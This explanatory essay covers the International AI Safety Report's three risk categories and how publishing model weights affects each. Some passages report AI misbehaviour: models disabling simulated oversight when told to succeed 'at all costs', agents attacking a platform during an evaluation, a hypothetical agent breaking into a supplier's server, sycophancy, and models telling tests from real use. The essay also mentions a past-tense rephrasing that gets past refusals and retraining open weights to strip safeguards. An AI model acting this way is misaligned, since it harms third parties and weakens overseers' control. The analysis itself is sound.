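# Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks: the three categories of AI risk and how releasing model weights changes each

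## General-purpose AI, model weights and degrees of release

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, generating images and operating a computer, whereas narrow AI does one kind, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned in 2023 to review the scientific evidence, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Those risks depend partly on how a developer releases a model. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. Anyone can then download, run and change the model, and nobody can recall it. Researchers disagree about how much publishing the weights adds to the risks.

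### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the Report in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. Independent researchers write the text and have full discretion over it. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the latest edition. The Report makes no policy recommendations. An asterisk marks each reference that comes from a for-profit AI company or has a majority of authors at one. This is useful because AI developers produce much of the evidence about their own products.

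The International AI Safety Report has three main editions. The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), was published in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), was published on 3 February 2026 with more than 100. The January 2025 panel had nominees from 30 countries, and the 2026 panel lists 29, with only the United States missing. Between the two full editions, the team published two shorter Key Updates. The second covered safeguards and risk management, according to AAP's press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

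The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its statements about what AI systems can and cannot do apply as of that date. It is narrower than its predecessor, covering only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving broader social effects to other bodies, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Bengio, who co-wrote the 2026 edition, also co-chairs that panel, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

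### What weights are

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in layers that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. If a unit receives the inputs 2 and 3 over connections with weights of 0.5 and −1, it computes 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = −2 and passes on a number that depends on this sum. A large model does the same with billions of weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion, and Bengio noted in the January 2025 edition that all of them fit on a USB stick.

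Training sets a model's weights. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been adapted to a particular use. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report on release policy, places open-weight models at the centre of the debate on openness because the weights capture what the model has learned.

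Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data to change its behaviour or skills. A hospital might fine-tune a model on X-ray images. A developer might ask people to rate the model's answers and then adjust the weights to favour the answers they rated highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning changes the same weights as pre-training but uses far less data and money. In one cheap form, distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples. They also cite a cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Even if that figure is far off, it is a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars that pre-training can cost. Someone who downloads finished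 weights avoids the cost of pre-training and can often afford to fine-tune the model.

Running a model, which specialists call inference, does not change its weights. The network uses them to compute an answer to the user's question. A provider may later use the conversation as training data. Running a model can take a lot of computing power, especially with recent "reasoning" models, which generate long intermediate steps before they answer.

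GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Most people use models only through such systems. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (March 2026) defines a closed model as one that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Outside researchers therefore cannot tell which part of the output came from the weights and which from the software around them.

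### Built-in and hosted safeguards

If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a bomb from household materials, the developer may have fine-tuned the model to make refusal its likely output to such questions. This is a built-in safeguard, meaning that it is part of the weights and is included when they are shared. Developers can also build in safety by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

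The same user might instead get the same refusal from a filter on the provider's servers, which scans each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and blocks whatever looks dangerous. This is a hosted safeguard, as are usage monitoring and account bans. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line between safeguards "baked into the model parameters" and external ones that act during deployment.

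A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can add external safeguards such as filters, but these protect only the hosted copy. Anyone who runs a private copy decides whether to add their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to external safeguards when explaining why the risks of open-weight models are fundamentally hard to manage.

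Neither kind of safeguard is dependable. A user who wants to hot-wire a car can ask innocent-sounding questions in separate conversations, one about where the ignition switch is and another about which wires connect to it. According to AAP, the second Key Update found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards in roughly half of cases with ten attempts. Reported success rates for attacks have been falling, but the closed models that people compare with open-weight ones still have imperfect safeguards.

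### Seven levels of access

Models can be released to different degrees, though public argument tends to treat them as either open or closed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) called this a false dichotomy and pointed to a gradient of release options by the researcher Irene Solaiman. Her scheme, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) quotes, has six levels. The scheme in the International AI Safety Report, adapted from work by Rishi Bommasani, has seven. It drops Solaiman's separate level for gradual or staged release, adds one for fine-tuning through a provider, and divides downloadable models more finely. The table below combines the levels and examples from the report's 2026 edition with the software comparisons from the January 2025 edition. "API" stands for application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends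 requests to another.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example | Comparable software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | A hedge fund's private trading algorithm |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) | Google Docs |
| API access to the model | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Squarespace |
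| API access to fine-tuning | Also fine-tune the model for their own needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Salesforce's development platform |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | Microsoft Word |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also obtain the training data and code, under a licence that limits use | BLOOM (BigScience) | Unreal Engine |
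| Fully open | Use, change and share all of it without restriction | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | Firefox, Linux |

Flamingo is an old example of a fully closed model, but developers still build them. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model that the company had not released to anyone solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard. Developers also use different levels for different models. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5 and in August 2025 published the weights of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first such release since GPT-2 in 2019.

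The largest difference between successive levels of release is between fine-tuning through an API and downloading the weights. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API can change its behaviour a good deal, but the provider runs the job and can inspect the data, refuse the request or close the account later. The provider loses these controls once someone downloads the weights. Bengio and colleagues therefore note that people often call all four of the more restrictive levels "closed", and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) likewise used the word for any release without the weights. The comparison with Microsoft Word is a little misleading here, because Word is hard to alter in any deep way, whereas someone who has a model's weights can retrain them.

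### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

People often describe any downloadable model as open source. The term comes from software, where an open source licence lets anyone read the source code and use, study, modify and share the program for any purpose. A model's weights are a poor equivalent of source code because they are produced by running training code on training data. Most developers who publish weights release neither the code nor the data.

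Meta's Llama models are open-weight but, by the usual standard, not open source. Meta publishes the weights and the code needed to run them. It withholds the training code, and its licence restricts what users may do with the models. Downstream developers can build products on Llama within those terms, but they cannot examine the full training data for errors or repeat the training to check Meta's account of it. Experts still disagree about which components a developer must publish for a model to count as open source.

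*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* defines a model as "open-weight" only if its developer releases, along with the weights, a full description of the architecture, enough code to run the model, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model handles.

Whether a model's weights can be downloaded matters more for risk than how the release is labelled. Bengio observed in the January 2025 edition that the full benefits of openness also require data, code and documentation, while many of the risks come from the weights alone. Licences do little to reduce these risks. Some, such as the Responsible AI License, forbid harmful uses, and the prospect of legal liability may deter some people, but a licence cannot physically stop a determined criminal.

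### Risk and risk factors

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A risk factor is a property or condition that can increase either one. Their example is poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for criminals to obtain an AI system and use it for harm.

A hypothetical company faces a 2% chance each year that a fraudster imitates its director's voice and talks an employee into transferring $1 million. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected loss of $20,000 a year. If a voice-cloning tool without safeguards becomes freely available and the chance rises to 3%, the expected loss rises to $30,000. If the company also relaxes its rules so that one employee can transfer $2 million without a second signature, the expected loss reaches $60,000. The tool and the relaxed rules are both risk factors, because the tool raises the probability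 of the fraud and the relaxed rules raise its severity.

Multiplying probability by severity is only one way to combine them, and it can give very different risks the same value. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $2 billion also has an expected cost of $20,000, yet few people would regard it as the same risk as the original fraud. The company could survive the fraud but might not survive a $2 billion loss. It could also estimate the risk of fraud from past cases, but would have to guess at the risk of the larger loss. AI risks range just as widely, from everyday fraud to catastrophes that have never happened.

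Publishing a model's weights is a possible risk factor rather than a harm in itself. It may raise the probability or severity of some harms, leave others unchanged and reduce a few. It is relevant to all three categories of risk, which may be why the subject has been hard to place in the Report. The January 2025 edition covered open-weight models in a section at the end of the chapter on risks, and the 2026 edition moved the subject to the chapter on managing risks.

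## The three categories: definitions, contents and origin

The International AI Safety Report has divided AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks since its interim edition of May 2024, but what these categories cover has changed. They describe how harm can come about, not how likely or serious it is.

### The glossary definitions

Bengio and colleagues define each category in the glossary of the 2026 edition. Malicious use is using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. A malfunction occurs when a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended and so produces incorrect or harmful output or disrupts operations. Systemic risks arise from how AI development and deployment change human behaviour, organisations or society, and only indirectly from what the AI can do.

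Malicious use depends on what a person intends, and it can happen even when the system isn't dangerous and its safeguards work. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a polite business letter and sends it to trick a company into paying a false invoice is using the chatbot maliciously, even though the same letter would be harmless if an honest person sent it. Bengio and colleagues sometimes call this "misuse", but in ordinary English that word also covers carelessness, such as a doctor copying a chatbot's diagnosis without checking it. Because the doctor means no harm, her mistake isn't malicious use under the glossary's definition.

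A malfunction is a gap between what a system does and what someone wanted it to do. It can happen without a crash or a programming error. In the interim edition, Bengio described chatbots that developers had trained to produce answers people would rate highly. Some learned to agree with their users' opinions, whether or not the opinions were true, because people tend to rate agreement highly. The training worked as designed but didn't produce the useful answers the developers wanted. Bengio also counted harm from misunderstanding as a malfunction risk, for example when misleading advertising persuades people to use a product for something it cannot do.

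The words "developer or user" in the definition do not settle whose intention counts when the two want different things. For example, a company might design a companion chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, and a lonely user who wanted an occasional chat might end up talking to it until three every morning. The chatbot would be doing what its developer intended but not what its user intended.

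The introduction to the 2026 edition defines systemic risks more briefly, as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, while Bengio and colleagues would discuss the same danger under malicious use.

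### Three questions for sorting a harm

Applying these definitions in sequence sorts harms into the three categories. If someone intended the harm, it is malicious use. If nobody did, but the system failed to do what its developer or user intended, it is a malfunction. If nobody intended the harm and the system worked as intended, but the harm came from widespread adoption of AI, it is systemic. Bengio and colleagues do not set out this procedure, but it follows their definitions closely.

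Suppose a retired teacher loses $5,000 of her savings. In one version, a fraudster clones her grandson's voice, phones her and begs for money to pay a hospital bill. The cloning tool imitates the voice as its developer designed it to. The fraudster intended the harm, so the answer to the first question is yes and the loss counts as malicious use.

In another version, she asks an AI agent (a system that can carry out tasks with little supervision) to pay her builder $5,000. The agent enters the wrong account number, and the money goes to a stranger who refuses to return it. This is a malfunction because the agent failed to do what she asked and nobody used it to hurt her.

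Suppose her pension fund takes investment advice from an AI model, as do dozens of other funds. Share prices dip, and the model advises each fund to sell some shares, which would be sensible for any one fund acting alone. All of them sell on the same morning, prices collapse, and her savings fall by $5,000. Nobody intended harm, and the model gave each fund the kind of advice it was meant to give. The harm is systemic because it came from so many funds relying on one model. Bengio similarly warned in 2024 that banks using the same model might unintentionally make similar choices and so destabilise markets.

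The teacher's loss is the same each time, so an investigator can't use its size to identify the category. Some harms fit none of the categories. If she followed a chatbot's correct instructions for clearing a gutter and fell off the ladder, the answer to all three questions would be no. Bengio and colleagues accept that their categories don't cover every risk and can overlap. Asking the questions in a fixed order gives each harm a single label, but it can hide an overlap, such as when a criminal exploits a faulty system.

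### Why the cause matters

Bengio and colleagues keep the three categories because the categories offer a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm. This is useful in practice because a harm's mechanism largely determines where researchers should look for evidence of it and who can prevent it.

Much of the evidence on malicious use comes from police reports, journalism and collections of incidents such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. These sources probably miss many cases, because people fooled by a fake voice are often too embarrassed to report it and companies do not like to admit being fooled. For rarer and more serious crimes, researchers have to test what a model could help a criminal do. Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from this work. Bengio noted in January 2025 that much of the research relevant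 to biological and chemical weapons is classified.

People who can intervene between the criminal and the victim are best placed to stop malicious use. In the teacher's case, the provider of the voice-cloning tool could close the fraudster's account, her bank could delay the transfer, and the police could arrest him. Making the tool more accurate would not protect her and might make the fake voice more convincing.

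She would want greater accuracy from the agent that paid the wrong account. Before release, developers can test a system on thousands of tasks, check the results for malfunctions and retrain it. A company that uses the system can restrict its actions or require a person to approve each payment. But Bengio wrote in 2024 that computer scientists could not guarantee that a general-purpose system would never do a particular thing. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that pre-release tests still did not reliably predict how systems would perform in real use, and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from the real world.

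Systemic risks are hard to find by testing a model because they arise from how thousands of people and organisations use it. Researchers need statistics on whole populations and must separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time. If publishers hire fewer junior writers after adopting AI, the cause could be AI or a fall in advertising revenue. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

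A single developer can do little about a systemic risk. If a company withdrew its writing tool to protect junior writers, publishers could buy a competitor's. Governments, regulators and large employers have more influence, because they can change the rules or practices that apply to everyone.

These differences are tendencies, and governments have some role in all three categories. The categories do not rank the risks. Malicious use ranges from fake nude photographs, which already harm many people, to AI-assisted biological attacks, which experts find hard to assess. Malfunctions range from a chatbot inventing a fact to the hypothetical loss of control over advanced AI systems. Saying that malfunctions are more dangerous than malicious use therefore means little unless the speaker specifies which malfunctions and which malicious uses.

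### What each edition covered

The table below lists the sections under each category in the three main editions, with slightly shortened titles, and shows where each edition covers open-weight models.

| | Interim edition (May 2024) | First full edition (January 2025) | Second full edition (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
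| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global AI research divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |
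| Open-weight models | A paragraph under "cross-cutting risk factors" | A section at the end of the chapter on risks | A section in the chapter on risk management |

Malicious use has had four sections in every edition. The largest change to them came in 2025, when the report added chemical attacks. The interim edition's section on dual-use science (research that can serve both good and harmful ends) dealt mainly with biology, and Bengio explained in it that too little scientific work existed to assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks.

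In the 2026 edition, the systemic risks category has two sections, down from six, and malfunctions has two, down from three. Malicious use still has four, so it now accounts for half of the eight sections on particular risks, compared with four of thirteen in each earlier edition.

Most of the cuts follow from the narrower focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which Bengio and colleagues call "emerging risks". They say this focus excludes subjects such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio writes in his foreword that the narrowing followed extensive consultation, and that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. In the introduction, they add that they chose to concentrate on the risks for which what they call the "evidence dilemma" is most acute. Governments facing this dilemma may choose measures that do not work if they act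 on thin evidence, or may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Bengio and colleagues count some risks, such as fraud with cloned voices, as "emerging" even though they already have documented victims. In January 2025, Bengio listed biased outputs and privacy violations alongside scams and non-consensual intimate images as well-established harms that no combination of techniques could fully prevent. The 2026 edition kept scams and intimate images but dropped the sections on bias and privacy, because Bengio and colleagues had left those risks to other bodies, not because developers had solved them. A reader who knew only the 2026 edition could easily conclude that bias and privacy violations had become less important.

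The narrowing also reversed earlier plans. In 2024, Bengio wanted the next edition to say more about the environment and the global AI divide, the gap between the few countries that develop advanced AI and the rest of the world. Both topics had sections in January 2025 but no longer do. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education and democratic processes. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

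The reasons for two other changes are less clear. Market concentration and the AI research divide lost their sections, but Bengio and colleagues do not list either among the subjects that the narrower scope excludes. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords, includes concentration of power among the issues the edition reviews, although it has no section. The edition also adds a section on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own beliefs and goals and act on them without undue influence. Bengio and colleagues do not explain the addition in their summary of changes since 2025. One plausible reason is that tens of millions of people now use AI companion apps, which has given researchers more to study.

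The removal of the section on market concentration from the 2026 edition affects any judgement about open-weight models. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that publishing weights could both help and harm competition, and that the lack of evidence about these effects was a key challenge for policymakers. Someone who assessed open release using only the 2026 edition's headings could overlook greater competition, one of its main possible benefits.

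The discussion of open-weight models later moved and grew longer. In 2024, Bengio gave them one paragraph and said that the interim edition did not assess their overall impact. He discussed them as part of a "cross-cutting risk factor", a condition that contributes to several risks. This factor was how fast a faulty or dangerous model can spread. He noted that publishing the weights lets more people find and repair faults in a model. Such repairs do not stop someone who wants to use the model for harm.

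The 2025 edition had a full section on open-weight models, with a title that referred to their impact on AI risks. The 2026 edition moved the section to the chapter on risk management and titled it "Open-weight models". The summary of changes gives no reason for the move, though it makes sense if open release is a risk factor rather than a harm in itself. But readers of the chapter on risks now have to look elsewhere to learn how open release affects each risk.

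### Where the categories came from

Similar divisions existed before the Report. The closest is in the essay *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), in which Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added structural risks to the then usual categories of accidents and misuse. They objected that those two categories concentrate on the last step before a harm, either the person who used the technology badly or the system that behaved unexpectedly. They added the third to draw attention to how technology changes the circumstances and incentives under which people act.

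Accidents correspond roughly to malfunctions, misuse to malicious use, and structure to systemic risks. The match is weakest for structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would count competition that pushes developers to neglect safety as a structural risk, but the interim edition treated it as a cross-cutting risk factor outside the three categories.

The British government published a discussion paper, *Capabilities and Risks From Frontier AI*, in October 2023, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park. It divided the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Both this paper and the interim edition, published seven months later, discussed cross-cutting risk factors separately and used the heading "dual-use science". But the interim edition listed loss of control as one of three malfunction risks instead of a category of its own, and moved bias from societal harms to malfunctions.

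The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the November 2023 summit, has the best-documented influence on the Report, though on its scope rather than its categories. The summit also led to the Report, and Bengio and colleagues cite the Declaration when they explain their focus on emerging risks. They quote its statement that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, and mention misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as examples. The governments also recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, which are close to the subjects the 2026 edition leaves to others. The Declaration did not divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

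The evidence that the 2019 essay and the government's discussion paper influenced the categories is circumstantial. The UK government, which published the discussion paper, later supported the interim edition through its AI Safety Institute, which hosted the secretariat. In the acknowledgements, the secretariat thanked the Centre for the Governance of AI for its comments. Dafoe had directed the Centre when the essay appeared. He also informally reviewed the 2026 edition, but the categories were almost two years old by then. These connections make it likely that the Report's writers knew the earlier schemes, but do not show that they took the categories from them. Each edition introduces the three categories without citing a source for the division.

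## Where the categories overlap, and other ways to divide the risks

An overlap between the three categories causes trouble only when it leads people to disagree about what to do about the risk, for example when a harm is a matter for the police under one category and for the developer under another. Four hard cases show how often this happens.

### When a model helps a criminal

Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past safety training with rephrasings as simple as a change to the past tense. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a petrol bomb can be asked how people used to make them, and it will answer.

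The man intended harm, so this is malicious use. It may also be a malfunction, depending on whose intention counts under the glossary's phrase "developer or user". The user got what he wanted, but the developer had trained the model to refuse. If going against either one's intention is enough, every successful attack on a safeguard is both malicious use and a malfunction, whereas if only the user's intention counts, this case is just malicious use.

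*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". This definition suits the chatbot but not a program that one criminal group builds for writing fraudulent emails and sells to another. The buyers use the program as the sellers intended, so their fraud is not misuse under this definition, although it is malicious use in the glossary's sense.

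Fine-tuning makes it even harder to say who the developer is. In the glossary, any organisation that adapts a model counts as an AI developer. A gang that downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests is therefore both the developer and the user of the new version. That version works as the gang intended but not as the original developer did, and the original developer has no control over the gang's copy.

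The ambiguity affects who should act. The police can pursue the man with the petrol bomb, and the developer can train the chatbot to recognise harmful questions phrased in the past tense. Anyone who insists on a single category might overlook one of these responses.

A remedy for one category can also worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, a system that follows instructions more faithfully malfunctions less often from its user's point of view, but it is also more useful to a criminal. They focus on future agents with general intelligence and think the conflict is avoidable in principle. To reduce it, they recommend making systems robust, controlling what they can do and, especially, governing them well. Readers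 therefore can't infer much about malicious use from a developer's claim that a model is better aligned unless the developer also explains whose intentions the model now follows.

### When an agent attacks without instructions

A company asks an AI agent to find out why its website is slow. The agent breaks into a supplier's server to read a file that might explain the delay. Nobody asked for or wanted the break-in. Real agents went further in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

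The break-in at the supplier is a malfunction under the glossary's definitions, because no person used the agent to cause harm. If the company's engineers notice the break-in and switch the agent off, the incident is a failure of reliability rather than a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

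Shah and colleagues would call the incident misalignment if the agent knew that its developer did not intend such break-ins, and a mistake if it took the supplier's server for one of the company's own. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should prevent many mistakes. To guard against misalignment, they recommend treating the system as an untrusted insider, like an employee suspected of spying, and limiting and monitoring its access.

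The company may also share the blame. In one laboratory experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. A manager who gave a real agent the same instruction would not intend a break-in, but she would be reckless. The definitions don't cover recklessness, so a resulting break-in would count as a malfunction even though she could have prevented it with better judgement.

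The label makes little difference to the supplier's first steps, blocking the intruder and repairing the weakness. It matters later, when investigators decide whether to look for a human hacker, examine the agent's training or review the permissions the company gave it. They may find more than one cause. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, and they recommend combining the remedies for misuse and misalignment in such cases.

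### When fakes undermine real recordings

Suppose a woman shows a court a genuine recording of her employer threatening her. The employer says it is a deepfake, an AI-generated recording of something that never happened, and the jury believes him. By then, thousands of people have made deepfakes for money or revenge. Each of those deepfakes was malicious use, but none depicted the woman or her employer, and nobody who made one meant to harm her.

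A jury that cannot tell fake recordings from genuine ones still has good reason to trust most recordings if one in a thousand is fake. If one in four is fake, a genuine recording is much weaker evidence. The damage depends on the total number of fakes, which no single forger changes noticeably.

Bengio and colleagues discuss this damage under malicious use. They mention the risk to court evidence and say that manipulative content could erode public trust in information "at a systemic level". Their glossary supports calling the loss of trust a systemic risk, since it is a change in how people behave. Shah and colleagues offer a sharper test, calling a risk structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. The woman's loss is structural by this test because stopping any one forger would not have helped her.

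Here the ambiguity greatly affects who should act. Arresting a forger protects his victims but does not restore trust in other people's recordings. To restore that trust, camera makers could digitally sign each genuine recording, a measure that Bengio and colleagues discuss, and courts could decide how much weight to give the signature. Camera makers and courts would have little to do in an ordinary fraud investigation.

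It is uncertain how much AI has already reduced trust. Bengio and colleagues cite industry-affiliated research in which only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. This suggests that AI fakes are still a small share of misleading content there, although people may fail to flag the most convincing ones.

### When people hand over control

Bengio and colleagues treat "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's attempts to control them, as a malfunction. In "passive" loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions or other important functions that they gradually give up control themselves. This could happen even if every system works as intended. The glossary defines passive loss of control by the broad adoption of AI, which makes it a systemic risk, although it isn't labelled as one. The 2026 edition covers similar scenarios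 only in part, under human autonomy.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper on AI risks to whole societies, includes a fictional story of how this could happen. Companies adopt software that advises managers, and the managers soon let it do their jobs. Automated companies work faster and more cheaply, so their competitors must also automate or fail. Some automated companies begin to supply one another with materials, energy, transport and machinery until they no longer need people. By the time people agree that these companies are using up farmland and drinking water, society depends on the companies too much to shut them down easily.

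The story shows how competition could lead to a handover that nobody chose, but is not evidence that this is likely. Critch and Russell also cite a real event, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage, which the people in the story cannot easily do.

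Treating passive loss of control as a malfunction is likely to lead to the wrong remedy. Developers can guard against active loss of control by testing a system for attempts to evade oversight and restricting its access to other computers. But making the system more reliable could increase over-reliance, because people delegate more to a tool that seldom fails. The organisations that use AI are better placed to address over-reliance. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which employers can use to check whether staff depend on AI too heavily. The two kinds of loss of control could also compound each other, since people who have lost the skill to judge an AI system's work may not notice when it starts to evade their oversight. Some researchers have raised this possibility for critical sectors, but Bengio and colleagues regard such wider effects as highly speculative.

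### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks in their introduction by widespread deployment, and in their glossary by changes in behaviour, organisations or society. The two definitions usually cover the same risks, because a technology normally has to spread before it changes a society.

Suppose 2,000 hospitals use the same model to calculate drug doses, and a faulty update makes it misplace a decimal point. Patients across the country receive the wrong dose on the same morning. This harm is systemic under the introduction's definition because it results from widespread deployment, but it is only a malfunction under the glossary's definition because no habit or institution has changed.

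A case can also fit the glossary's definition but not the introduction's. Three companies might compete to build a better model, and each might cut its safety testing from six months to six weeks. The glossary's definition applies because AI development has changed how the companies work. The introduction's definition does not, because nobody has deployed the new models yet.

The third meaning, in the EU's AI Act, is almost the reverse of the glossary's. It covers risks specific to models with "high-impact capabilities", whereas the glossary excludes risks that come directly from what AI can do. The risks must also affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act ties systemic risk to individual models and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more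 than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a model can qualify before many people have used it.

The difference is clearest in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The Code lists four systemic risks for developers of the most capable models to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
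- harmful manipulation

None of the four risks on the Code's list has a section under systemic risks in the 2026 edition. The two risks that do, disruption to jobs and threats to human autonomy, are not on the list, although developers who sign the Code also agree to look for risks that it doesn't list.

"Publishing weights increases systemic risk" can therefore be two different claims, and evidence for one would not support the other. An EU lawyer might take it to be about weapons and cyberattacks, with consequences for the developer's legal duties, while an economist reading the International AI Safety Report might take it to be about jobs.

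### Four rival schemes

Shah and colleagues group risks that call for similar remedies, mainly by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse the user is an adversary, and in misalignment the AI is. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of several people, organisations or systems. Allan Dafoe co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 one that divided risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks, and the two schemes are similar. The main change is that misalignment and mistakes replace accidents.

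That change separates malfunctions in which a system fails to understand a situation from those in which it understands but acts against its developer's wishes. But it also requires investigators to establish what an AI system "knows", a word that Shah and colleagues acknowledge using very broadly, to include even an "instinctive" bias that a model has learned. Researchers often cannot trace how a model reached a particular output, so two investigators could easily classify the same incident differently. The scheme also reflects what a developer can do. Shah and colleagues leave two of their four areas, mistakes and structural risks, out of the paper's scope, partly because they expect mistakes to cause severe harm less often and consider structural risks much harder for a developer to address.

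Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, look for the immediate cause of a catastrophe. They identify four sources, each with its own kind of cause:

- malicious use, an intentional cause
- AI races, an environmental or structural cause
- organisational risks, an accidental cause
- rogue AIs, an internal cause

Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme draws attention to the organisations that build AI. If a laboratory with poor safety practices caused a catastrophic accident, they would call it an organisational risk and place the fault in the laboratory, while Bengio and colleagues might call it a malfunction of the AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat competition as a separate source of risk. The 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report discusses competition between developers in its chapter on risk management, as a reason companies may invest too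 little in safety.

The scheme's disadvantage is that its four sources of risk overlap. A race might lead a company to neglect safety and then release a rogue AI, so one catastrophe could have three of the four sources. A race is also more like a risk factor than a harm. Because the scheme is about catastrophes, it offers little help with everyday harms such as phone scams that use a cloned voice.

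Critch and Russell classify harms to society by accountability. They ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology:

1. Is there a unified group that is primarily accountable for it?
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society?
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk?
4. Did they intend harm?
5. Were they acting for a state?

The answers lead to one of six types. Each question has only two answers, so every harm to society fits somewhere. The method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to make sure they have considered every way a machine can fail. Critch and Russell point out that covering every harm is not enough to make a classification useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover them all.

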